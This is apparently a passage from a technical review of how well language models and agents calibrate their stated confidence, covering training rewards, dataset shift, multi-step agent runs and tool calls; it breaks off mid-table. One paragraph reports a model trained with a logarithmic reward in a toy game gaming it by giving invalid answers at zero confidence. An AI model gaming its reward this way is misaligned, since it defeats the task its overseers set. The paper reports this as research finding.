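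Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence $c$. With $Y=1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it receives

$$R = Y - (c - Y)^2$$

This is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence. A correct answer at 0.9 earns 0.99, a wrong answer at 0.9 loses 0.81, and a wrong answer at 0.2 loses only 0.04. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

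$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[R] &= p - \left[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\right]\\ &= p^2 - (c-p)^2\end{aligned}$$

The second line is largest when $c = p$, so the model does best by reporting the true chance that its answer is right. It then earns $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules lack this last property. With a logarithmic score in place of the squared error, an honest answer with an even chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0. In a toy prediction game, a model trained with the logarithmic reward gave an invalid answer at zero confidence almost every time. Its ECE was 0 and so was its accuracy. (The same reward caused no such collapse on ordinary questions.)

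The proof's guarantee is limited because the expectation is an average over the training questions. Suppose that answers based on a single vague paragraph are right 30% of the time in training. The model then gets the highest average reward by stating 0.3 whenever it has only such a paragraph. This holds even if similar answers in another subject are right 60% of the time, because questions from that subject don't contribute to the reward.

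### One training set, six new ones

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both needed paragraphs present and on six other datasets. Each cell below gives the HotpotQA figure, then the average over the other six.

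| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence, ordinary reward | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Token probabilities of the answer, ordinary reward | 0.36 → 0.42 | 0.36 → 0.42 | 0.72 → 0.60 |
| Probe, ordinary reward | 0.10 → 0.38 | 0.24 → 0.38 | 0.55 → 0.53 |
| Separate fine-tuned classifier, ordinary reward | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.66 → 0.58 |
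| Stated confidence, calibration reward | 0.03 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.69 → 0.68 |

The calibration reward gave the best results on the new datasets and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. On the new datasets, average ranking barely changed, but ECE was seven times as high as on HotpotQA. The probe transferred badly, as in the 2024 experiments by Orgad and colleagues.

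The reward itself produced most of the benefit. When the model skipped its written analysis, its ECE on the new datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write such an analysis reduced its ECE on those datasets only from 0.46 to 0.39. Researchers have since applied similar rewards to search agents and to whole agent runs.

The results behind these averages differ greatly between datasets. SimpleQA has questions about obscure facts, and GPQA has multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. The last column gives the Brier score for assigning every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's true accuracy on that dataset.

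| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, calibration reward | Brier, calibration reward | Brier, base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 62% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
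| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

On CommonsenseQA, average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most 0.09, so most of the ECE of 0.30 must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA, accuracy was so low that average confidence could not fall far below it, so most of the error must be overconfidence. The model was more confident on CommonsenseQA than on SimpleQA, but the difference was too small to match the gap in accuracy. TriviaQA, where calibration degraded least, was about as difficult for the model as HotpotQA.

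The ordinarily trained model looks better calibrated on CommonsenseQA only by luck. It stated confidence between 85% and 100% on every dataset, and it was right about 91% of the time on this one.

On the six new datasets, the model trained with the calibration reward clearly did better than always reporting the base rate only on TriviaQA. This is a demanding comparison, because an operator would need marked answers from the new dataset to know its base rate. Still, on most of these datasets, the model's miscalibration outweighed the information gained from variation in its confidence.

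### Confidence before and after reasoning

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the question, and the training target is the share of its attempts at that question that succeed. After answering, it estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and the target is whether it is. If a model solves a question in six of ten attempts, the first target is 0.6 for every attempt, while the second is 1 for the six correct answers and 0 for the other four.

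They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with numerical answers. For comparison, they also trained the same models with the ordinary reward and with Damani and colleagues' calibration reward. Each of the last three columns gives ECE, then the Brier score. For CALIBER, both are calculated from the second confidence. The accuracies are for CALIBER.

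| Test | Model | Accuracy | Ordinary reward | Calibration reward | CALIBER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 7B | 78% | 0.211 / 0.210 | 0.092 / 0.142 | 0.028 / 0.130 |
| Mathematics | 30B | 82% | 0.162 / 0.166 | 0.029 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.115 |
| GPQA | 7B | 38% | 0.609 / 0.609 | 0.149 / 0.265 | 0.093 / 0.246 |
| GPQA | 30B | 58% | 0.400 / 0.399 | 0.130 / 0.260 | 0.025 / 0.205 |
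| TriviaQA | 7B | 63% | 0.317 / 0.303 | 0.161 / 0.198 | 0.082 / 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 57% | 0.418 / 0.418 | 0.144 / 0.197 | 0.111 / 0.170 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 5% | 0.789 / 0.687 | 0.546 / 0.399 | 0.296 / 0.163 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 5% | 0.942 / 0.936 | 0.437 / 0.268 | 0.399 / 0.214 |

At both model sizes, CALIBER had the lowest ECE and Brier score on GPQA and TriviaQA of the seven versions Finlay and colleagues compared. The 30B model's ECE was almost as low on GPQA as on mathematics.

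SimpleQA was the hardest shift because the models answered only 5% of its questions correctly, after learning to state confidence on problems they solved about 80% of the time. The smaller CALIBER model greatly lowered its confidence, to an average between 0.25 and 0.35, but a calibrated average would have been 0.05. Always forecasting 5% would have given a Brier score of about 0.05, far better than CALIBER's 0.163. Distance from mathematics can't be the main reason for the poor calibration, since TriviaQA also consists of short factual questions and ECE was much lower there.

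Finlay and colleagues also trained a version of CALIBER with the two targets swapped, so that the first confidence learned from single attempts and the second from the success rate over all attempts. On mathematics, the swapped 7B model had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER (0.024 against 0.028). Testing the 7B models only on mathematics would therefore have favoured the swapped version, although it was worse on every new dataset at both sizes. On SimpleQA, the swapped 7B model's ECE was 0.529 against CALIBER's 0.296.

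The other case is a 30B model that stated confidence only before reasoning. Its ECE on mathematics was an excellent 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, barely better than chance. It had apparently learned to state nearly the same number for every problem, and that number was close to its accuracy on mathematics but not on other subjects. On SimpleQA, its ECE was 0.756.

### Training on agreement instead of correctness

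Calibration rewards require answers marked as right or wrong. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) instead use agreement between a model's answers. They ask the model each practice question twice and record only whether the two answers match. One match is weak evidence about a single question, but matches across hundreds of questions show how often the model repeats answers with a given feature.

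In the main version, a probe learns to predict agreement from the model's activations. A calibrator, fitted on further pairs of answers, then converts the probe's scores into confidences using a non-decreasing step function. In use, the model answers only once. A simpler version skips the probe and applies the same kind of calibrator to token probabilities.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models. When practice and test questions came from the same dataset, the simpler version was better calibrated than the probe, with an average ECE of 0.069 against 0.083. Uncorrected token probabilities averaged 0.197.

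They then replaced the test data with mathematics problems in other languages, a different mathematics dataset, or a different dataset of factual or science questions. Each cell shows ECE, then the Brier score.

| Source of confidence | Other languages | Other mathematics | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 0.135 / 0.169 | 0.101 / 0.127 | 0.290 / 0.315 |
| Token probabilities with agreement calibrator | 0.081 / 0.153 | 0.140 / 0.153 | 0.180 / 0.257 |
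| Probe trained on agreement | 0.076 / 0.139 | 0.095 / 0.126 | 0.157 / 0.244 |
| Sample agreement over 100 answers | 0.045 / 0.079 | 0.035 / 0.066 | 0.141 / 0.184 |

The calibrated token probabilities transferred well between languages but badly between mathematics datasets, where the correction made calibration worse overall. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relationship between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. For example, if an average token probability of 0.95 goes with 90% agreement on one set of problems and 70% on another, a calibrator fitted on the first set converts 0.95 to 0.90 on both, which is 0.20 too high on the second. The average token probability over a long solution also depends on features such as the solution's length and how much routine text it contains, which can vary between datasets even when the model is right equally often.

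Sampling 100 answers bases confidence on the model's answers to the new question, so it has no fitted conversion that could go out of date. It had the best scores under all three changes but took a hundred times the computation. Its ECE on factual and science questions was still 0.141, four times its level on mathematics, so agreement among the answers predicted correctness less well there. The probe cannot correct for this, because it learns to predict agreement. Zollo and colleagues prove a guarantee for their calibrator, but it covers only agreement, and only on questions from the same distribution as the practice questions.

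### Harder questions or unfamiliar ones

A new dataset can raise ECE in two ways, which the metric does not distinguish. The questions may be harder, so a model whose confidence stays high is wrong more often. They may also be unfamiliar, so the signs the model relies on no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the ordinarily trained model's ECE is within 0.01 of its error rate on all seven datasets, as it would be if the model claimed to be certain of every answer. The rise in ECE from 0.37 on HotpotQA to 0.46 elsewhere therefore reflects lower accuracy. It doesn't show that unfamiliar subjects made the model worse at judging its answers, because its confidence carried no information about their correctness on HotpotQA either.

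A cleaner separation requires testing two models on the same hard questions when only one of the models has trained on similar questions. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) report figures that allow this comparison in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on school science questions from a collection with two parts, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. ARC-Challenge contains the questions that simple word-matching programs failed to answer.

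| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, early-model method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 18.3% | 9.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | 17.2% | 3.6% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, moving from easy to hard questions raised ECE by nearly 12 percentage points. Training on the hard questions reduced that increase by only one point, so almost all of it came from the questions' difficulty.

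The last column is for Xie and colleagues' method, which keeps the model's predictions close to those it made early in fine-tuning, before it became overconfident. With this method, training on the hard questions removed most of the increase, so unfamiliarity accounted for most of what remained after the general overconfidence was gone. The method's advantage over other methods is less certain, because Xie and colleagues did not compare it with temperature scaling or deep ensembles on these questions, and they chose how early a model to use separately for each dataset. The result for ordinary fine-tuning doesn't depend on those choices.

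If the questions are only harder and the model still tends to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, a modest number of marked answers can show how far to lower its confidences. If that ranking has failed, lowering them will improve ECE without helping anyone find the wrong answers. Damani and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.73 on both TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA but only 0.55 on GPQA, so its large calibration error on CommonsenseQA was probably easier to correct than its poor ranking on GPQA.

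### Frontier models on very hard questions

The newest models can be well calibrated on questions they usually get right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions as agents, asked each model for a confidence between 0 and 100. In the audit's "clean" condition, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 of its 123 answers a confidence of at least 90, and 95% of those were correct. It was overconfident on the 20 answers it rated in the eighties, getting 65% of them right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers in the top range, so its confidence gives an operator little help in choosing which answers to check. Across the whole audit, models that reported 90% to 100% confidence were right far less often than that.

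Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, is much harder. *HLE-Verified* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and found an accuracy of 40.4% with a calibration error of 56%. Some of that error came from faulty questions and answers in the exam. Correcting them raised accuracy to 48.2% and lowered calibration error to 49%. On the corrected items alone, calibration error fell from 74% to 45%. The corrected calibration error for the whole exam is still close to the model's 52% rate of wrong answers, which suggests that the model claimed near-certainty on most questions.

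Open research problems are harder still, and no model can have memorised their solutions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it thought it could settle with a probability of at least 0.5, and state that probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model had settled nine of these.

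| Stated probability | Problems | Mean probability | Share settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

The mean probability was 0.617, the success rate was 0.103, and ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, compared with 0.093 for always forecasting the success rate. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of the problem to another statement as a full proof.

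The request may have inflated the stated probabilities. It required 100 problems with at least an even chance of success, whether or not the model could find that many, and did not allow probabilities below 0.5. Choosing problems by their stated probability would not by itself make a calibrated forecaster overconfident, because calibration has to hold at each probability separately.

Ranking degraded much less, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.75, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would have gained by starting with the problems it was most confident about, though the evidence is thin. Two shared arguments account for five of the nine successes, so the problems were not independent tests of the model's judgement.

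## Why an agent in a new environment differs from a classifier on shifted data

In almost all the experiments so far, researchers chose the inputs in advance. A classifier that mislabels one blurred photograph still gets the same next photograph, but an agent's next input depends on its last action.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write the uncertainty of a whole run as a sum. Let $a_t$ be the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation that follows it, such as a new page or an error message. If $U$ is a measure of uncertainty such as entropy, then

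$$U(\text{run}) = U(\text{request}) + \sum_t \bigl[\,U(a_t \mid \text{history}) + U(o_t \mid a_t, \text{environment})\,\bigr]$$

A model that answers one question takes a single action and receives no observations. The methods in the earlier sections estimate the term for that action, and the other terms in the sum apply only to agents.

### Actions determine the next inputs

Suppose an agent booking a train enters the return date in the departure field. The site finds no trains, so the agent removes other filters, and a few steps later it is on a page for coach tickets that no test run reached. The agent's own error, rather than a change in the site, has led it to inputs unlike those its operator used to check its calibration.

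Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for programs that learn by imitating an expert. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains, the cost of errors can grow with the square of the run's length, because a learner that leaves the expert's path may be unable to get back. Take an agent that errs 1% of the time in situations the expert would encounter. Over 50 independent questions, it would make 0.5 errors on average. If an error in a 50-step run spoils that step and all later ones, the expected number of spoiled steps can be as high as

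$$\sum_{t=1}^{50} 0.01 \times (50 - t + 1) = 12.75$$

With 100 steps, the figures are 1 and 50.5. This is a worst case, since an agent can undo some mistakes on a website with a working back button. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes the same drift away from the training data in software agents trained on another model's runs, and says that longer runs make it worse.

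An agent's errors also stay in its context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models become more likely to make mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, although reasoning before each answer reduced it.

Lin and colleagues measured what happens after a first error in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores under a 50-step limit. They counted a step as wrong if it increased the number of steps still needed, which a built-in planner calculates. They tested two small open models, and average confidence in the first wrong action was 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B. In about 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been, but only 10% and 8% of those runs succeeded. Based on the published totals, about 78% and 71% of runs without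 a wrong step succeeded. Lin and colleagues blame the steps used to undo the damage, but some of the difference probably arises because harder tasks cause both more errors and more failures.

Operators can cause a shift by replacing the model, even if the website stays the same. A different model makes different choices and reaches different pages, so a calibrator fitted on the old model's runs may not suit the new one.

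### The environment responds

A coding agent can run tests on its patch, and a failure may show that the patch is wrong while there is still time to fix it. A classifier gets no such feedback on its predictions.

Uncertainty is traditionally divided into epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which nothing would reduce. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that this distinction becomes subjective once a model can ask questions or look things up. If a user asks when a film came out without naming a country, the question has no single answer. That ambiguity is irreducible for a model that must answer immediately, but a model that can ask which country the user means could remove it. An agent may therefore have low confidence at the start of a run only because it has not yet gathered the information it needs.

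Many methods for combining uncertainty across steps ignore this. If $U$ is entropy, no term in the sum above is negative, so the total cannot fall during a run, even after the agent asks a question whose answer resolves its uncertainty. Oh and colleagues call for estimates that can fall when an action provides useful information.

But a response can also make a mistaken agent more certain. If the agent searches for hotels in the wrong Springfield, the tool returns a list with prices and dates that doesn't reveal the error. Mao (2026) argues in *Thesis Proposal* that a confident mistake can in this way raise an agent's apparent certainty at the next step. Oh and colleagues reported a result that fits this account on τ²-bench, a customer service test in which an agent talks to a simulated user and calls tools. On its telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed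 runs than of successful ones. Misleading observations may explain this, but an agent may also become more certain as it settles on a bad plan.

### Familiar controls can do something new

Suppose a shop's "Continue" button used to open an order review page, and now places the order. This is concept shift. An agent that learned the old behaviour sees the same page and has no reason to lower its confidence before clicking. Averaging several models would not help, because all of them would have learned the old behaviour.

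Unlike the advertising classifiers of 2019, an agent usually sees the result of its click, so it may discover the change after one mistake. That mistake could be as minor as opening the wrong menu or as serious as charging a credit card.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a theoretical version of this problem, in which an agent learns from demonstrations and then the effects of its actions may change in any way. The method gives guarantees by allowing the agent to stop. It needs records of runs in the new environment, but nobody has to label them. Those records show what happened after each action, which the old page layout cannot show.

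### Uncertainty in the tool

Suppose a coding agent writes a correct patch and is certain that it is correct, but one test in the suite fails at random 10% of the time. If acceptance requires one clean run of the suite, the patch has only a 90% chance of being accepted. Five models could all agree that the patch is correct without revealing the random failures, but running the test ten times probably would reveal them.

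Lin and colleagues point out that calibrating or averaging models cannot measure noise in tools, because that noise is not in the models' parameters.

The probability that an agent's model assigns to a response is a poor measure of how variable the responses are. Oh and colleagues compared the agent's probabilities for the simulated user's messages in τ²-bench with those of the model that wrote the messages, and the two distributions differed markedly.

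### The outcome belongs to the whole run

An operator usually wants to know whether the booking or the patch is right, which depends on many steps together. Perfect calibration at each step does not give that answer. If a task has two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, and both must succeed, multiplying gives 0.81. If both fail only when the login session expires, the true chance is 0.90. If their failures never coincide, it is 0.80. Lin and colleagues give the general formula for two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes:

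$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In Qwen3.5-9B's ALFWorld runs, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.490, while the measured rate of 20 steps without an error was 0.622. Multiplication underestimated the measured rate because the outcomes of steps in the same run were positively correlated.

Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can err in the other direction. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues had a model answer four independent questions in a row. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 for getting all four right. In the condition where they could separate the causes, overconfidence on single questions had about ten times the effect of correlation between questions.

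Averaging confidence measures over an agent's steps does not predict success well either. Oh and colleagues averaged token probabilities, entropy and stated confidence over each τ²-bench run, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. The AUROC for predicting success ranged from 0.47, slightly below chance, to 0.69. One reason is that an agent choosing between two equally good fixes for a bug is uncertain about what to do but likely to succeed.

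Researchers also have few ways to check an agent's confidence during a run. Only four of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed label every turn as right or wrong.

### What could replace a deep ensemble

Deep ensembles did well in 2019 because separately trained networks made different mistakes. Training a frontier language model five times would cost too much for almost any operator, so operators can instead sample one model repeatedly or query models from different developers.

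The most direct comparison of their errors comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. If $n$ equally accurate answers have errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is as good as the average of

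$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. Thirty answers from one model are then worth 1.10 independent answers, and thirty from different models are worth 1.65. Different models are clearly better, but still far from independent. Five of them are already worth 1.49, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

Larger models share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini have correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, which suggests that disagreement could become a less useful sign of error as models improve.

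Agreement among a model's repeated answers can be a badly misleading sign that they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to GPQA's expert-written science questions. In 77% of GPT-4.1's sets, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate overall, but it reached that level of agreement in only 62% of its sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.

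*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested whether measuring disagreement between models improves uncertainty estimates based on repeated sampling from one model. The table gives AUROC on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions.

| Model | Its own repeated answers | Disagreement with other models | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
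| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.764 | 0.520 | 0.753 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.716 | 0.506 | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.645 | 0.639 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.810 | 0.447 | 0.833 |
| Granite 3.0 8B | 0.644 | 0.488 | 0.661 |

Disagreement with other models was close to useless by itself for four of the five, but adding it to repeated sampling improved the ranking for four of the five and raised the average from 0.716 to 0.753. Some of the gain could come from having more answers to compare, since the combined score requires running more models.

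Another method takes less compute. It runs the first model's answer through a second model and measures how improbable the words are under that second model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.73 for this method on MMLU's exam questions, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. Results on trivia were mixed. Gorbett and Jana did not claim to beat repeated sampling, which can rank answers better but takes 10 to 100 times as much compute.

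Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than disagreement is that something is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software migration in which developers accepted translated code with a silent error, which they found only because a second model's version behaved differently.

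All these comparisons used fixed questions or pieces of code, and none measured how calibration changes in a new environment. Sampling is also harder with agents. Ten samples at each of 50 steps require 500 generations, and repeating a whole run repeats actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. A second model can at least assess a proposed action before the agent carries it out.

### Stated confidence against a step counter

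Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent's stated confidence gives an operator more information than the number of steps it has taken. At every step, the agent estimated the probability that the whole run would succeed. The baseline was a simple statistical model fitted on other runs of the same task, with the step number as its only input. Besides the two ALFWorld models, they tested Qwen2.5-32B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 HotpotQA questions with a search tool and a limit of six steps.

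The table covers the three open models. In the last three columns, the figure for stated confidence comes first, then the figure for the step number.

| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 / 0.046 | 0.251 / 0.228 | 0.591 / 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 / 0.021 | 0.300 / 0.168 | 0.533 / 0.755 |
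| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 / 0.009 | 0.595 / 0.089 | 0.293 / 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number did better than stated confidence on every measure. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means that its confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, the differences were too small to be conclusive. Stated confidence was clearly better than the step number only for Gemini, and only at ranking runs. Gemini's ECE of 0.248 was more than 0.2 worse than the step number's.

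The step number predicts the outcome well on ALFWorld because successful runs finish sooner, while failing ones continue towards the limit. An agent still working at step 45 will probably fail. The models' calibration gaps show that they did not lower their confidence nearly enough to reflect this. On ALFWorld, "early" and "late" mean the first and last ten steps. On HotpotQA, where runs are much shorter, they mean earlier and later steps.

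| Model and task | Early gap | Late gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models became more overconfident as runs went on, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 observations. The success rate among unfinished runs falls with each step, so the population of remaining runs changes even in a familiar environment. A correction fitted on all steps together may not account for this change. For Qwen2.5-32B, such a correction reduced overall expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

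The experiment did not compare familiar environments with unfamiliar ones, and the step counter would also be less reliable in an unfamiliar one. If a redesigned website doubles the number of clicks a booking needs, a run may be going well at step 20, but a counter fitted on the old site would predict failure.

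## 2025 to 2026: agents using unseen tools and live web search

Few experiments have compared how confident an agent is in familiar and unfamiliar environments. The most informative ones change a single part of the environment, such as the tool the agent calls or the search engine that supplies its evidence.

### Confidence in calls to unseen tools

A tool call is a short piece of structured text, for example the name of a weather service followed by a city and a number of days. Programmers call the interface that receives it an API. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, estimate whether a call is correct before the agent executes it. They suspected that a call which takes shape gradually over a model's later layers is more trustworthy than one that changes sharply in the last few. Their method, MICE, has five steps:

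1. The model writes the tool call, choosing the most probable token each time.
2. MICE turns the activations of every earlier layer directly into tokens, as if that layer were the last. With $h^{(i)}_{t-1}$ for layer $i$'s activations at the previous position and $W_{\text{out}}$ for the matrix that converts final activations into a score for each token, the layer's token at position $t$ is $\operatorname{argmax}\, h^{(i)}_{t-1} W_{\text{out}}$.
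3. A separate language model scores how similar each layer's text is to the final call.
4. MICE multiplies the token probabilities of the final call to get a raw confidence, leaving out formatting tokens that appear in every call.
5. A small classifier, either a logistic regression or a random forest, converts the similarities and the raw confidence into a probability that the call is correct.

Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so its classifier takes 31 similarities and one raw confidence as inputs. When a user asked about the chance of rain in Sydney, layers 5 and 15 produced gibberish, layer 25 produced words like "weather" and "Sydney", and layer 31 came close to the final tool call.

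Subramani and colleagues used simulated requests for 50 APIs. They trained the classifier on 1,500 cases, 30 for each API, and tested it on 750 others. They counted a call as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. They also trained versions without any cases from the API being tested.

The table compares results on familiar and unseen APIs. Calibration error is a variant of ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins. Utility is the agent's score when it executes only calls whose confidence exceeds a threshold suited to the penalty for a wrong call. A correct call scores 1, a wrong call loses the penalty, and no call scores 0. The "average" column covers the whole range of penalties, and "high risk" means a penalty of 9.

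| Model | Classifier | Calibration error, familiar → unseen | Average utility, familiar → unseen | High-risk utility, familiar → unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | Logistic | 0.037 → 0.036 | 0.125 → 0.114 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Llama3-8B | Forest | 0.040 → 0.065 | 0.144 → 0.096 | 0.024 → −0.016 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Logistic | 0.050 → 0.054 | 0.071 → 0.061 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Forest | 0.032 → 0.050 | 0.104 → 0.073 | 0.023 → −0.008 |
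| Llama3.2-3B | Logistic | 0.025 → 0.032 | 0.073 → 0.064 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Forest | 0.041 → 0.061 | 0.095 → 0.049 | 0.013 → −0.068 |

The logistic version was almost as well calibrated on unseen APIs as on familiar ones. The random forest had higher utility on familiar APIs for all three models, but its calibration error rose by about half or more on unseen ones. Its high-risk utility on unseen APIs was negative, so an agent that relied on it would have done worse than one that never called a tool. A likely reason is that a random forest can learn patterns specific to one API, while a logistic regression gives each similarity a single weight across all APIs.

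The logistic version had a high-risk utility of exactly zero, the same as an agent that never acts. It was well calibrated, but its confidence probably never exceeded the 0.9 threshold, so it did not help an agent choose which risky calls to make.

It is less clear how much the similarities between layers contributed to the transfer. Two simple corrections of Llama3-8B's raw confidence reduced its calibration error on familiar APIs from 0.184 to about 0.04, as low as MICE's. The main results don't report how those corrections perform on unseen APIs, so the corrections might have transferred as well as MICE did.

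The shift was also mild, because all 50 APIs came from one simulated dataset and the language model saw solved examples from that dataset before writing its calls. This shift is easier than the one from trivia to pronouns, on which the probes of Orgad and colleagues failed. The test also didn't cover familiar APIs whose behaviour has changed. *The ACUTE Protocol* has since applied the general approach more widely, estimating confidence from activations for tool calls, exam questions and summaries of scientific documents, in six models from four families.

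### Search results and error messages

MICE scores a tool call before the tool responds. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to stated confidence after the response. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters, in three conditions: answering from memory, using a tool it had only received instructions for, and using a tool it had learned to use through reinforcement learning. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, for mathematics.

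The confidence figures below are averages over the questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions.

| Test | Tool | Accuracy: memory / instructed / trained | Confidence when wrong: memory / instructed / trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | search | 15.5% / 34.3% / 43.1% | 0.879 / 0.901 / 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | search | 18.7% / 22.4% / 27.4% | 0.859 / 0.911 / 0.967 |
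| AIME 2024 | code | 12.2% / 4.4% / 18.2% | 0.968 / 0.915 / 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | code | 15.7% / 5.8% / 19.8% | 0.968 / 0.904 / 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | code | 63.4% / 48.6% / 77.0% | 0.971 / 0.913 / 0.890 |

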